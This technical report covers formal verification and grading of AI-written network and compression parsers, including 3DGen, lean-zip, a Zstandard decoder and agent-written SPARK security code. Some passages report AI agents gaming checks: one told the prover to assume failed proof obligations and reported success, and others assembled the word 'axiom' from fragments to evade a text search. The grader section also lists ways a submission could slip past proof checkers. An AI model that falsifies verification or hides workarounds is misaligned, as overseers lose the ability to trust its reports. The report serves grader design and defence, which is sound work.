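A specification written from code tends to describe what the code already does, which helps with the proof. But if the code has a bug, the specification may well include it, so an easier proof doesn't make code the better source for a grader.

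### 3DGen

*Intent Formalization* (2026) still uses 3DGen as its example of a complete path from a prose standard to verified code. Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues built 3DGen on GPT-4 (*3DGen*, 2024). Its success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well current models would do, but its methods for checking descriptions are still useful.

Three GPT-4 agents produce the 3D description. One reads the internet standard and explains the format, one writes the description using the language manual, and one coordinates the work and runs the tools. The agents correct the errors that the compiler reports, and repeat this until the description passes a set of test packets or they reach the limit of 15 rounds.

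The tests come partly from recorded packets and partly from a program called 3DTestGen, which translates a description into logical formulas and uses the theorem prover Z3 to find a byte string that the description accepts, or one that it rejects. It repeats this for different branches of the description to produce varied tests. Given two descriptions, it can also search for a message that one accepts and the other rejects. If Z3 proves that no such message exists in either direction, the two descriptions accept the same messages, whatever their length.

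Fakhoury and colleagues used Wireshark, a popular program for inspecting network traffic, to decide which test packets were valid. They gave 3DGen five attempts at each of 20 formats, including IPv4, TCP and DHCP, and it produced at least one passing description for nine. They concluded that the other 11 failed because Wireshark had misclassified packets, mostly by accepting ones that violate the standard. Two of the researchers corrected the classifications by hand, after which 3DGen had a passing description for all 20.

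The corrections were made after the descriptions had failed, so the second result isn't an independent test. Some of the corrections also look wrong. The paper says Wireshark fails to enforce a rule that the reserved bits in VXLAN, a protocol for virtual networks in data centres, must be 0. But the VXLAN standard requires senders to set these bits to 0 and receivers to ignore them. The paper also lists a rule that TCP's window field must not be 0, but a TCP receiver sends 0 to pause the other side's transmission. Wireshark was right to accept the packets in both cases.

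For seven of the formats, the developers of EverParse had already written descriptions by hand, and 3DTestGen compared these with the generated ones:

| Formats | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|
| IPv6, Ethernet | equivalent |
| UDP, ICMP, VXLAN | mistakes in the handwritten description |
| IPv4, TCP | rules missing from the generated description |

The handwritten UDP description lacked a condition on the length, and the other two handwritten descriptions each had a field that was too short. EverParse's developers accepted corrections for all three. The generated TCP description had passed all the tests, but it was much less thorough than the handwritten one, with 45 lines instead of 161. For IPv4, Fakhoury and colleagues generated new tests from the handwritten description, and 3DGen then produced two descriptions equivalent to the handwritten one using these tests.

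### PARVAL

Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Large Language Models for Validating Network Protocol Parsers*, present PARVAL, a system that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two descriptions of the same format, one from the standard and one from an existing program. They tried it on Bidirectional Forwarding Detection (BFD), a protocol that routers use to quickly detect failed connections between them, and on its C implementation in the routing software FRRouting.

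Parsing code in a real program is often scattered over many files. PARVAL starts from the function that receives packets, follows the data through the code, and collects all the code that checks the packet's contents into a single function. A model writes a description of this function in the 3D language, and PARVAL tests whether the function and the description agree on generated packets. The model then writes a second description from the standard, and a person compares the two descriptions. This comparison took about 20 minutes.

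The description of the code was complete, with 11 fields and four conditions. The description from the standard had 37 fields and 15 conditions. All 15 conditions were correct, but they covered only 58.3% of the conditions Zheng and colleagues had found in the standard by hand.

The two descriptions differed in 36 places. Two of these were mistakes by the model. Another 32 came from seven bugs in the program, five of them previously unknown. Each of those five was a missing check on authentication data.

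The standard requires the packet length to be at least 24 and the Detect Mult field not to be 0, but it states both rules in its section on receiving packets, well away from the field descriptions. Zheng and colleagues say the standard omits these rules, and they attribute the last two differences to that omission. They attribute the low figure of 58.3% to the standard only implying many of its conditions, but some of the missing ones may, like these two rules, be stated explicitly in another section.

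Comparing the model with the program can't reveal a bug if both omit the same condition from the standard, because the two then agree.

### Checking a description without reading it

A compiler for format descriptions finds contradictions and unsafe arithmetic. For example, 3D's compiler rejects a condition that subtracts one field from another unless an earlier condition ensures that the result isn't negative. EverParse and EverCDDL also reject many ambiguous formats. But a compiler has no access to the standard, so it will accept a consistent description of the wrong format.

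Recorded traffic can show that a description is too strict, because the parser will reject real messages. But a rejection can also mean that the equipment violates the standard, as with the base stations whose 5G messages VUPER rejected. Recordings are much worse at showing that a description is too lenient, because they contain few invalid messages. One of 3DGen's descriptions of ARP, a protocol that finds hardware addresses on a local network, wrongly allowed any amount of extra data at the end. It passed its tests because none of the invalid test packets had extra data.

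Existing programs can also be used to check how invalid messages should be handled, but their behaviour can differ from the standard. Wireshark, for example, uses the same code for several versions of a protocol, so it accepts packets that a particular standard forbids. A description that matches an old parser exactly will also preserve its mistakes. This is a risk for AutoParse, which Ramananandro presented in 2025 as work in progress. AutoParse isolates the parser in an old program, uses 3DGen to write a description that matches its behaviour, and replaces the old parser with verified code. The replacement has no memory errors, but it may still misread messages as the old parser did. Ramananandro states in the slides that the right behaviour can't be inferred from an imperfect program or incomplete documents, and that people therefore have to keep reviewing descriptions.

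Comparing independently written descriptions makes this review much easier. When two descriptions disagree, 3DTestGen produces a message that only one of them accepts, and a person can look up the relevant passage of the standard instead of reading both descriptions in full. Of the eight formats for which 3DGen produced several passing descriptions, seven had at least two that differed in meaning. Fakhoury and colleagues suggest that a user could keep the stricter one. That was correct for ARP and IPv4, but it would be wrong for reserved bits that receivers must ignore.

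Agreement between two descriptions of a format is weaker evidence, because two authors can misread a standard in the same way. After EverParse's developers corrected their VXLAN description, 3DTestGen proved it equivalent to the generated description. Both therefore appear to reject packets with nonzero reserved bits, contrary to the standard.

These comparisons also do not check what the fields mean. One IPv6 description had separate fields for the traffic class and the flow label, and the other had a single 28-bit field for both. 3DTestGen correctly reported that they accept the same packets, but a program that needs the flow label can get it directly only from the first. PARVAL ignores field names too. If two descriptions of the sensor format assigned the numbers 1 and 2 to opposite kinds, both methods would find them equivalent, and only a test vector would expose the mistake.

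## What happened when AI agents wrote parsers or serializers together with proofs?

In 2026, AI agents began writing parsers and serializers together with proofs about them. The best-known result is lean-zip, a compression library in Lean. A compressor is a serializer whose input can be any byte string, and the matching decompressor is the parser.

The library handles zlib, gzip and ZIP files, which normally store their contents in the DEFLATE format. A compressor divides the data into blocks and usually shortens each block in two ways. It replaces repeated sequences with references to earlier occurrences, up to 32 KiB back, and gives frequent symbols shorter codes (Huffman coding). Project Nayuki hosts a copy of the DEFLATE standard.

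Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, started the project as an experiment with Claude, which had no special training in theorem proving. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (CC, 2026) counts about 660 Claude sessions and 653 merged sets of changes between 19 February and 22 April. The main theorem was ready by 28 February. According to de Moura, Claude first wrote a readable version of the library and ran zlib's existing tests on it. It then proved the theorems and began work on a faster version, with a proof that the two versions are equivalent.

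### The lean-zip theorem

With shorter names, the main theorem is

```
theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (hsize : data.size < 2^30) :
  decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

Here `data` is any byte string, and `level` is a compression setting from 0 to 255 (programs normally use 0 to 9). The condition `hsize` limits the data to less than 2^30 bytes, or 1 GiB. The result `.ok data` means the decompressor succeeds and returns the original data. This theorem states the value round trip for the zlib format, and Claude also proved it for gzip and for DEFLATE without a header.

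The 1 GiB limit comes from the proof, not from DEFLATE. Lean normally accepts a recursive function only if it can establish that the function terminates. One common solution is to give the function "fuel", a counter that goes down at every step, and to return an error if the counter reaches zero. Proving the function correct then requires showing that the fuel lasts long enough. De Moura explains that Claude chose a size limit for which it could complete the proof, and that a human engineer would probably have removed the limit.

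By June 2026, the fixed limit was gone. The version on Lean's website lets the caller choose a maximum output size:

```
theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8) (limit : Nat)
    (hsize : data.size ≤ limit) :
  decompress (compress data level) limit = .ok data
```

The theorem now covers data of any size, as long as the caller's limit is at least that large. The limit can also help protect a server from attackers who send small files that expand to exhaust its memory. A megabyte of DEFLATE data can expand to about a gigabyte. But the theorem doesn't guarantee this protection, because it covers only data that fit within the limit, so a decompressor that ignored the limit could also satisfy it.

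### What ties the code to DEFLATE?

The following pair also satisfies the theorem:

```
compress(data, level)  = data
decompress(b, limit)   = b if b has at most limit bytes, and otherwise an error
```

The proof is trivial, but no other program could open the "compressed" files, and the decompressor would return real zlib files without decompressing them. As with the relabelled sensor formats, the round-trip property doesn't determine which bytes represent which data.

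The theorem also doesn't require the output to be shorter than the input. No lossless compressor can shorten every input, because there are fewer short byte strings than long ones. Even conformance to DEFLATE wouldn't ensure any compression, since the standard allows uncompressed blocks of up to 65,535 bytes. A compressor could put everything into such blocks, adding about five bytes per block, and every DEFLATE decompressor would read the result correctly, so a grader who cares about compression has to measure it.

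Files from other programs are a more serious gap. A DEFLATE compressor can end blocks in different places, and can either refer back to repeated text or write it out again, so most data have an enormous number of encodings. The theorem covers only the ones lean-zip's own compressor produces, at most 256 for any given data, one for each compression level.

The main evidence that lean-zip implements DEFLATE is therefore the zlib test suite. De Moura considers the passed tests confirmation that the Lean and C versions behave the same way. The strength of this evidence depends on the tests. The do-nothing pair above would pass a test that compresses data and decompresses the result, but it would fail a test that starts from a stored zlib file. According to kim-em's *lean-zip*, the library also includes bindings to the C version of zlib, so testers can compress with one implementation and decompress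 with the other.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a study of the library from April 2026, mentions further proofs about Huffman codes and CRC32 checksums. Neither the study nor de Moura's essay mentions a theorem that compares the decompressor with an independent definition of DEFLATE. Such a definition is possible. Senjak (2018) formalized the DEFLATE standard by hand in Rocq, tested the formalization, and proved that a compressor and a decompressor are inverse to each other.

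### Fuzzing lean-zip

For the April study, a researcher had Claude attack the library. The researcher first removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude wouldn't give up early on code it knew to be verified, and removed the C bindings. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours on six parts of the library, including gzip decompression and ZIP extraction. It used AddressSanitizer and similar tools to detect invalid memory accesses, and wrote 48 files modelled on known zlib vulnerabilities.

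In 105,823,818 fuzzing executions, Claude found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. This is good evidence for writing parsers in Lean, but weaker evidence for the value of the round-trip theorem. Almost all fuzzed inputs are byte strings that the compressor would never produce, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Lean's ordinary array operations are safe even without a proof about the program. The tools looked for crashes and memory errors, so they could have missed incorrect output from the decompressor.

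Claude did find a denial-of-service vulnerability in the archive parser. A ZIP archive gives the compressed size of each file in it, and lean-zip tried to read that many bytes without checking that number against the size of the archive. A 156-byte archive that gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The standard `unzip` program does this check.

The archive parser had no theorems, and kirancodes.me describes the bug as a missing specification. As with Heartbleed, though, a round-trip theorem would not have ruled out the bug, because the library's own serializer writes correct sizes. The parser needs a property that covers every input, for example that it never requests more bytes than the archive contains. A proof that the parser always returns a value or an error would not be enough, because programs in Lean's logic can't run out of memory.

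Claude also found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for compiled Lean programs. To store n bytes, the runtime allocated 24 + n bytes and calculated this sum in 64 bits. With n = 2^64 − 1, the sum wrapped around to 23, and the program could then read far more data into the buffer than would fit. A 156-byte ZIP file triggered the overflow, as did a five-line Lean program that didn't involve compression. The bug affected every version of Lean up to that time.

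No theorem about lean-zip could have excluded this bug, because the theorems treat a byte array as a mathematical object and assume that the runtime implements it correctly. The runtime is therefore part of the trusted base. The bug was not in the kernel, which checks proofs, and the theorems remain valid.

On Hacker News, several readers objected to the study's title because neither bug was in code that Lean had proved correct. One asked whether anybody would blame a test suite for a bug in a file it didn't cover. The researcher replied that the whole binary is a fair target, since people who lose their bitcoins to a buffer overflow won't care that it was in the runtime.

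The objection is right about the proofs, but it is easy to lose track of which code they cover. The study itself calls the stripped library "purely the verified code", even though it still contained the unverified archive parser. Someone who reads only that a library is verified is even less likely to know which functions that includes.

### A decoder for Zstandard

A round trip needs both a parser and a serializer, so developers who write only a decoder have to prove something else. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a decompressor for Zstandard, a newer format than DEFLATE. The developer wrote it in Lean and gave the hardest proofs to language models.

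These proofs concern FSE, the part of Zstandard that gives frequent symbols shorter encodings. An FSE decoder is always in one of several numbered states. Each state stands for a symbol and has a range of possible next states, and the decoder reads just enough bits to choose among them. In an example with 16 states, numbered from 0, five stand for the symbol B:

| State | Bits to read | Possible next states |
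|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 0–1 |
| 15 | 1 | 2–3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4–7 |
| 5 | 2 | 8–11 |
| 8 | 2 | 12–15 |

The compressor works backwards from the end of the data, so the next state is already fixed when it chooses a state for B. Because the five ranges cover every state exactly once, there is always exactly one state for B that can lead to that next state.

The decoder builds its table of states from the probabilities of the symbols. The models proved four properties of every table it builds:

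- The table has the right number of states.
- Each symbol has the right number of states for its probability.
- Every possible next state exists.
- For each symbol in use and each next state, exactly one state with that symbol leads there.

This took about 20 minutes and a fraction of the quota of a $20 monthly subscription. The models also had to change the code that builds the table, which was originally imperative, because Lean's proof tools work less well with that style.

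The four properties still don't determine the table. If a program shuffled the table's rows, all four would hold, because none of them depends on which state number a row has, but the decoder would decode real files incorrectly. The theorem also applies only when the construction succeeds, so a function that always fails would satisfy it. The developer used the three sample tables in the Zstandard standard as tests. These tests would catch a function that always fails and almost any shuffling.

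Other proofs in the decoder replace run-time checks. For example, one type of block contains a single byte for the decoder to repeat. A short proof shows that the content of such a block always has length 1, so Lean accepts code that reads the byte without a run-time check that it exists. The decoder is about ten times slower than the standard `zstd` program.

### Rewriting a Linux parser

*Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes another parser without a serializer. USB cameras send Linux a descriptor that lists their video formats and frame sizes. The C code that parses it had a buffer overflow in 2008 and an out-of-bounds write in 2024, which attackers used to unlock phones. A team at the company Runtime Verification rewrote the parser in safe Rust and proved some of its properties in Lean, using language models at every step.

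The team used the old parser as the specification for the new parser's results. A fuzzer gave both parsers the same input and compared their results field by field. After some corrections, the parsers agreed in all 54,019 executions of the final run. Such a comparison also depends on how testers compile the existing code. One disagreement disappeared when the team compiled the C code with the Linux kernel's own settings, which determine what happens when a signed number overflows.

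This disagreement led the team to a bug in both parsers. The parsers calculate the size of a video frame in bytes by multiplying the bits per pixel by the width and height, then dividing by 8. The product can be too large for a 32-bit number. For example, with 32 bits per pixel, a width of 16,384 and a height of 8,192, the product is exactly 2^32 and wraps around to 0, so the parsers record a frame size of 0 instead of 512 MiB.

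Once both parsers returned the same wrong number, comparing them could no longer reveal the bug. The team found it by looking at the number itself. A size of 0 makes the video setup fail, and the consequences are worse on kernels that treat warnings as fatal. Someone else had reported the bug ten days earlier, and the team eventually submitted a series of patches for it.

The team proved in Lean that the Rust parser has no undefined behaviour on any input. Klaus notes that much of this holds automatically for safe Rust. A parser that always fails or never finishes would also satisfy the property.

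A second property is that the parser never panics on well-formed input. The parser goes through the descriptor twice, first counting the entries to reserve memory and then writing them. The 2024 vulnerability arose because the first pass could count fewer entries than the second pass wrote. The team proved that this can't happen in the new parser, but in August 2026 the full theorem still depended on four unproved lemmas. The team takes its definition of "well-formed" from the parser's own validation rules, so the theorem won't cover any valid descriptor that those rules exclude by mistake.

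Aleph, an AI prover from Logical Intelligence, found a mistake in the team's own specification. The first version of the lemma about counting looked obviously true, but Aleph found a counterexample in which a running total overflowed, so the team added the missing bounds. A prover can expose a false statement in this way, but it won't expose one that is too weak, because a weaker statement is easier to prove.

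### Security software in Ada/SPARK

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports on a larger collection of agent-written programs, including implementations of TLS, SSH and a certificate authority. GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8 wrote them in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada. The tool GNATprove turns the claims about such programs into small proof obligations and tries to prove each one. It proved all 49,280 in the collection.

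A supervisor reviewed the work and gave general directions but wrote no code or proofs for the agents. Supervision took about six hours for FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key that is meant to resist quantum computers. A junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable implementation and proof. Philipp estimates that supervision took 20 to 40 times less effort than verification by hand, but the estimate relies on this single comparison.

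For most of the collection, the proofs rule out only run-time errors, such as overflows and out-of-bounds array accesses. For the certificate authority's DER, X.509 and HTTP parsers, GNATprove also proved that the fields the parsers find are where the format's grammar puts them. This is the closest any of these projects comes to verifying agent-written parsers against a grammar. However, the agent also wrote the specifications, so the result depends on a person checking them against the standards.

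FrodoKEM distributes the bits of a message over 64 numbers, with two bits per number in its smallest version and three or four in the larger ones, but the agent's encoder always used two. GNATprove had proved that the code had no run-time errors, and the smallest version passed its official test vectors. Only the vectors for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

The proofs for FrodoKEM covered only run-time errors and did not specify what the encoder should compute, although Philipp presents this case as a correct proof of a wrong specification. The value round trip would have been enough to reveal this bug. The middle version has 192-bit messages, but 64 numbers with two bits each can hold only 128 bits. No decoder could recover the message, so the agent could not have proved the round trip.

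A round-trip proof would not have caught one mistake in the agent's SSH code. SSH computes each encryption key by hashing four items in a fixed order: the shared secret, a hash of the key exchange, a letter that identifies the key, and the session identifier. The agent swapped the second and third items. The swapped order is also unambiguous, and GNATprove proved every obligation. The handshake with OpenSSH, a widely used SSH program, appeared to succeed because that step doesn't use these keys, but the two programs then disagreed on the first encrypted packet. Two copies of the agent's code would have communicated successfully.

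The agents also tried to bypass the prover. In an early version of another cryptographic module, an agent failed to prove some obligations, told GNATprove to assume them, and reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and the agents' instructions now forbid using assumptions to silence failed proofs. The agent then began excluding parts of the code from verification. Some code, such as the code that handles network connections, legitimately needs such exclusions, so they can't be banned automatically and a person still has to review the code to enforce the rule.

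## How can a grader for AI-written parsers be built from a grammar?

A grader can require an AI system to prove its parser and serializer correct, or it can test them. Published tools cover most steps of either approach, but none of the projects discussed so far combines them into a grader for parsers. This report therefore combines them in the two designs below, using the sensor format as the example.

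The closest existing system is Djinnlang (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026), a language in which people write only specifications. A conventional program translates each specification into statements for the verification tool Dafny. A language model then writes the code and the proofs, and Dafny checks them.

### Grading by proof: setting the task

The grader starts by translating the format description into a relation F between values and byte strings. In Lean, the result for the sensor format could look like this:

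```
inductive Kind | temperature | humidity

structure Reading where
  kind : Kind
  payload : List UInt8
  short : payload.length ≤ 255

def code : Kind → UInt8
  | .temperature => 1
  | .humidity => 2

def F (v : Reading) (b : List UInt8) : Prop :=
  b = [code v.kind, UInt8.ofNat v.payload.length] ++ v.payload
```

`UInt8` is the type of bytes, and the last line means that b consists of the kind byte, the length byte and the payload. Everyone has to trust this file, so a program should generate it the same way for every format.

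Before anybody writes a parser, the grader should prove two facts about F:

```
theorem unambiguous (v w : Reading) (b : List UInt8) :
  F v b → F w b → v = w

theorem encodable (v : Reading) : ∃ b, F v b
```

For the sensor format, both proofs are short. If b encodes v and w, its first byte determines the kind of both, and everything after the second byte is the payload of both. Djinnlang requires the language model to prove the same two facts for every function: at most one output satisfies the specification, and at least one does. No algorithm can detect ambiguity in every grammar, but a model can search for a proof in each case, and the checker only has to verify it. If the search fails, the grader still can't determine whether the format is ambiguous.

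These checks are worth the effort because formal specifications often contain mistakes. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) examined CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming tasks with handwritten specifications in Lean, and found 80 specifications that were arguably wrong. The CLEVER team accepted every finding. In 48 of the 80, the idea was expressed incorrectly in Lean, most often by writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q".

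A sensor specification with this mistake might require the kind to be temperature *and* the first byte to be 1, instead of requiring the first byte to be 1 *if* the kind is temperature. Humidity readings would then have no encoding, and the proof of `encodable` would fail. Neither fact would rule out a swap of the codes 1 and 2, so the grader should also check that F contains a few test vectors.

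### The theorems that the candidate has to prove

The grader's file then declares the two functions and the theorems about them. Lean's keyword `sorry` marks whatever is still missing:

```
def parse (b : List UInt8) : Option Reading := sorry
def serialize (v : Reading) : List UInt8 := sorry

theorem parser_sound (b : List UInt8) (v : Reading) :
  parse b = some v → F v b := sorry

theorem parser_complete (b : List UInt8) (v : Reading) :
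  F v b → parse b = some v := sorry

theorem serializer_correct (v : Reading) :
  F v (serialize v) := sorry
```

`some v` means that the parser succeeds with value v, and `none` means that it fails. The first two theorems are the two halves of the parser condition given earlier, that the parser returns v for b exactly when F links b and v. *CBCL* has the same two kinds of theorem for its message parser. The round trips need no separate theorems because, as shown earlier, they follow from these conditions when each value has one encoding.

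Here is what happens to three faulty submissions:

| Submission | Value round trip | Byte round trip | `parser_sound` | `parser_complete` | `serializer_correct` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| parser rejects everything | false | true | true | false | true |
| both functions reverse the payload bytes | true | true | false | false | false |
| parser ignores trailing bytes | true | false | false | true | true |

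The parser that rejects everything fails on 1, 2, 0, 215, because F links these bytes to a reading and the parser returns `none`. The pair with the wrong byte order passes both round trips, but its parser returns the payload 215, 0 for the same bytes. The last parser accepts 1, 2, 0, 215, 9, which F doesn't link to any reading.

Djinnlang can also define a parser through its printer, as with the Ethereum decoder described earlier. Henniger and colleagues do this for whole numbers. The resulting parser rejects " 12" because the printer never writes a leading space. To allow spaces, they replace the printer with a relation that links each number to many strings.

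### Checking a submission

A submission that compiles may still prove nothing, since Lean compiles files that use `sorry` in place of a proof. Lean also lets users declare new axioms, which it accepts without proof. The grader therefore needs a stricter check, such as `verify_proof`, a tool in the free cloud service AXLE (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026). The tool compares the candidate's file with the grader's and rejects a submission that still contains `sorry`, uses an axiom other than Lean's three standard ones, changes a theorem's statement, or uses functions marked as unsafe.

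Axiom Math's *verify_proof* documentation describes a feature that suits parsers well. The candidate may fill in definitions that the grader left as `sorry`, here `parse` and `serialize`, but must leave all others unchanged, so it can't redefine F to fit its own code.

Xin and colleagues report that in a benchmark by the company Math Inc, the coding agents Codex and OpenCode submitted solutions that compiled but relied on a workaround. One of them assembled the word "axiom" from "ax" and "iom", so a text search for the keyword would have missed it. `verify_proof` rejects this because it examines what Lean has accepted, not the text. Henniger and colleagues rely on a text search for forbidden words, which is safer in Dafny because Dafny has no macros that could assemble one. Their tool also translates the specification again before each check, in case the model has altered the translated copy.

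Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows why the list of axioms matters. Lean can evaluate an expression by its logical definition or by running compiled code, and the two disagreed for one function that extracts part of a string. Given an extremely large position, the definition returned the empty string and the compiled code returned the whole string. The researchers used both results to derive a contradiction, and from that Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's editor displayed its usual check marks, but the list of axioms included an extra one for compiled evaluation.

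`verify_proof` doesn't detect every trick. A program that runs while Lean reads the file can insert a theorem without passing it through the kernel, and AXLE accepts the result. Xin and colleagues chose this limitation for speed and recommend an additional, stricter checker for code from adversaries. Lean's manual puts unreviewed AI output in that category and recommends a sandboxed checker called Comparator. Users can turn on a second, independent kernel in Comparator, according to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index. Proof checkers have had soundness bugs, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) advises anyone who handles malicious proofs to keep the second kernel up to date as well.

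Xin and colleagues compared three checkers on 1,000 real requests:

| Checker | Median time | Requests decided within 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| AXLE | 0.97 s | 100% |
| SafeVerify | 10.1 s | 99.9% |
| Comparator | 95.7 s | 93.8% |

AXLE and Comparator agreed on all 938 requests that both decided. A grader could therefore use AXLE while the candidate is still working and Comparator for the final verdict.

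### When the theorems hold but the program is wrong

A candidate could define `parse b` as "the reading v for which F v b holds, if there is one". Lean permits this definition, using one of the three standard axioms, and the proofs are then easy. But like the definition of the Ethereum decoder, it gives no method for finding v, so it cannot be run. Axiom Math warns of a similar problem with mathematical questions, which a candidate can often "answer" just by restating them. The grader therefore has to compile the parser and run it.

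The compiled parser can also differ from the one in the theorems, because Lean's `implemented_by` attribute makes the compiler use a different function. Library authors use it to substitute faster code, and according to Lean's manual, every such replacement is trusted code. A candidate could prove the theorems about a simple parser and attach the attribute so that users run something else. The theorems would still depend on the same axioms, and none of the rejection messages that Axiom Math lists is about this attribute. The grader should forbid it in submissions, along with `extern`, which substitutes code from outside Lean.

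Even without these attributes, a bug in Lean can make the compiled program differ from the proved one. If a text parser had used the string function that Trail of Bits examined, its theorems would have described the empty string while the compiled program returned the whole text. A few tests of the compiled program are therefore useful even after a complete proof.

### Grading by test

For the test grader, the candidate submits only code. The grader also needs a verified parser and serializer for the same format, for example from EverParse or Vest. It then proceeds as follows:

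1. Generate readings of both kinds, with payloads of 0, 1, 2, 254 and 255 bytes and random lengths in between. The candidate serializes each reading. The grader compares the bytes with the verified serializer's output and has the candidate parse them again.
2. Change valid messages in ways that the format description suggests: set the kind to 0 or 3, make the length one too large or too small, remove the last byte, or add one.
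3. Give every changed message to both parsers. They must both reject it or return the same reading. If the candidate accepts the message, it must also be able to serialize the result back to the same bytes.

The parser that rejects everything fails step 1. The parser-serializer pair that reverses the payload passes both round trips, but its serializer's output differs from the verified serializer's. The parser that ignores trailing bytes fails step 3. If a format allows several encodings per value, the grader must drop the last requirement of step 3 and rely on comparison with the verified parser.

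For very short messages, the grader can simply try everything. The number of byte strings of up to three bytes is

```
1 + 256 + 256² + 256³ = 16,843,009
```

Only 514 of them are valid readings, two with an empty payload and 512 with a one-byte payload. At 40,000 messages per second, the test takes seven minutes. Testing all four-byte strings would take another 30 hours, and testing every longer string is impractical.

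Random tests don't help much with rare faults. Suppose the parser fails on a single 32-bit value, such as one particular four-byte payload. Even if all the tests use payloads of this length, the probability that a million of them find the fault is

```
1 − (1 − 1/2³²)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.02%
```

It takes about three billion tests to have an even chance of finding the fault. A fuzzer that tracks which branches the program takes may find it sooner, but someone who plants such a fault on purpose can hide the comparison that triggers it. A proof of `parser_complete` rules out the fault.

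### VUPER's tests of eleven parsers

The best evidence on this kind of testing comes from Zhou and colleagues, who used their verified VUPER parser to test other parsers for UPER, a bit-packed encoding used in mobile networks. As far as is known, people wrote most or all of the tested parsers, but the method would be the same for AI-written ones.

Seven of the parsers were open source: asn1c, pycrate, asn1tools, TITAN, rasn and two from srsRAN, a software project for mobile networks. The other four were commercial. Two of these were versions of a parser called ProASN, taken from the radio chips of the Samsung S21 and the Google Pixel 6. The researchers located the parsing functions in the chips' software and ran them in an emulator. They could not decode the resulting values, so for these two they compared only how many bits each parser consumed.

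The fuzzer was a version of AFL++ that understood the structure of ASN.1 messages, so that it could change a field and still produce a plausible message. For each message type, the researchers ran it five times for 24 hours. These are the results for one important type of 5G message:

| Parser | Inputs | Saved disagreements | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| asn1c | 8 million | 736 | 75 (10.2%) |
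| pycrate | 3.3 million | 1,203 | 12 (1.0%) |
| ProASN | 1.7 million | 112 | 4 (3.6%) |
| Objective Systems | 16 million | 1,682 | 8 (0.5%) |

The false alarms came from VUPER's strict rule about padding bits. To sort the other disagreements, the researchers made VUPER report why it had rejected each message. Thousands of cases came down to 20 types of inconsistency:

| Violated property | Types | Example |
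|---|---|---|
| parsed values satisfy the format's limits | 2 | a parser accepts 7 for a number from 1 to 6 |
| value round trip | 6 | ProASN misreads messages with more than 64 extensions |
| byte round trip | 12 | a parser accepts the length 29 in two bytes instead of one |

Four of the 20 types occurred in every parser, so comparing the parsers with each other could not have revealed them. Zhou and colleagues classify three types as exploitable vulnerabilities and another six as aids to other attacks. For example, only ProASN accepted an unknown extension whose stated length was longer than the message. A fake base station could send such an extension to find out whether a phone has a Samsung chip.

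They used the three vulnerabilities in four attacks on open-source network software:

- A fake 4G base station announces seven mobile operators, although the format allows only six. The phone software accepts the list and later tries to send back the number of its chosen operator. The number doesn't fit into the field, and the program crashes.
- During a 5G handover, a compromised base station sends another one a list that is too long. The receiving station accepts it, fails to encode it again for the phone, and crashes.
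- An unknown extension makes a 5G phone misread which of two keys to use. Phone and network can no longer decrypt each other's messages, and the connection ends.
- A similar misreading during a 4G handover gives the phone wrong radio and security settings, so the handover fails. The phone might also choose weaker encryption than the network intended.

The first two attacks used OpenAirInterface, whose parser comes from asn1c, and the other two used srsRAN. A grader that tried to serialize every parsed value would have found the faults behind the first two, because OpenAirInterface crashed when its own serializer rejected the value.

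The researchers also compared VUPER with two methods that need no verified parser, using five open-source parsers and messages between vehicles. Deliberately invalid inputs from an existing generator revealed 2 of 14 types of inconsistency. Comparing the five parsers revealed 5, and only VUPER found the other nine. But VUPER had already found all 14 types before the comparison, so its perfect score was guaranteed, and the other methods got no credit for finding anything it might have missed.

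VUPER is fast enough for this job. It parsed 6,394 downlink messages in 0.17 seconds, compared with 0.04 seconds for asn1c and 0.63 seconds for pycrate, which is written in Python. Developers have fixed several of the flaws, including both missing limit checks in asn1c. Samsung acknowledged four findings in ProASN.

### Cost, partial credit and wrong verdicts

Proofs shift most of the work to the candidate. Henniger and colleagues had two AI systems implement three specifications of 70 to 166 lines: a Sudoku solver, a compressor and an interpreter for a small programming language. Both systems proved all 256 obligations. GPT 6 Astra took 33 minutes and an estimated $47, including a round of optimization, while Claude Fable 5.1 took 21 hours and $1,026. A parser for the sensor format should cost far less than the compressor, whose specification requires the shortest possible encoding. The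 grader can check a proof in seconds or minutes. Tests require no extra work from the candidate, but the grader may need days of computing time for each format and then has to sort the disagreements.

Partial credit based on tests is hard to interpret, although it is easy to calculate. In VUPER's experiments, more than 99% of the generated inputs caused no disagreement, even for parsers that an attacker could exploit. Counting types of fault, or scoring valid and invalid messages separately, is more informative. With proofs, the grader can give credit for each theorem, and AXLE lists the declarations that failed. Proving `parser_sound` alone should earn no credit, though, because a parser that rejects everything satisfies it.

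A missing proof also doesn't mean that the code is wrong, because the candidate may have written a correct parser and run out of time on the proof. The checkers can also wrongly reject a submission. SafeVerify rejected seven submissions that AXLE and Comparator accepted, only because Lean had given private helper functions different internal names in the two files.

Accepting bad code is worse, and the most likely cause is a wrong specification. Sosso and colleagues found 34 flawed specifications in CLEVER for which Claude still proved an implementation correct. Both graders depend on the format description, so a mistake there affects both. The test grader can also miss a rare fault, or reject correct code when the verified parser is stricter than the standard. If the budget allows, it makes sense to run tests first, because they quickly produce a concrete message that the parser gets wrong,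 and then require proofs from submissions that pass.

### Requirements that the grammar doesn't contain

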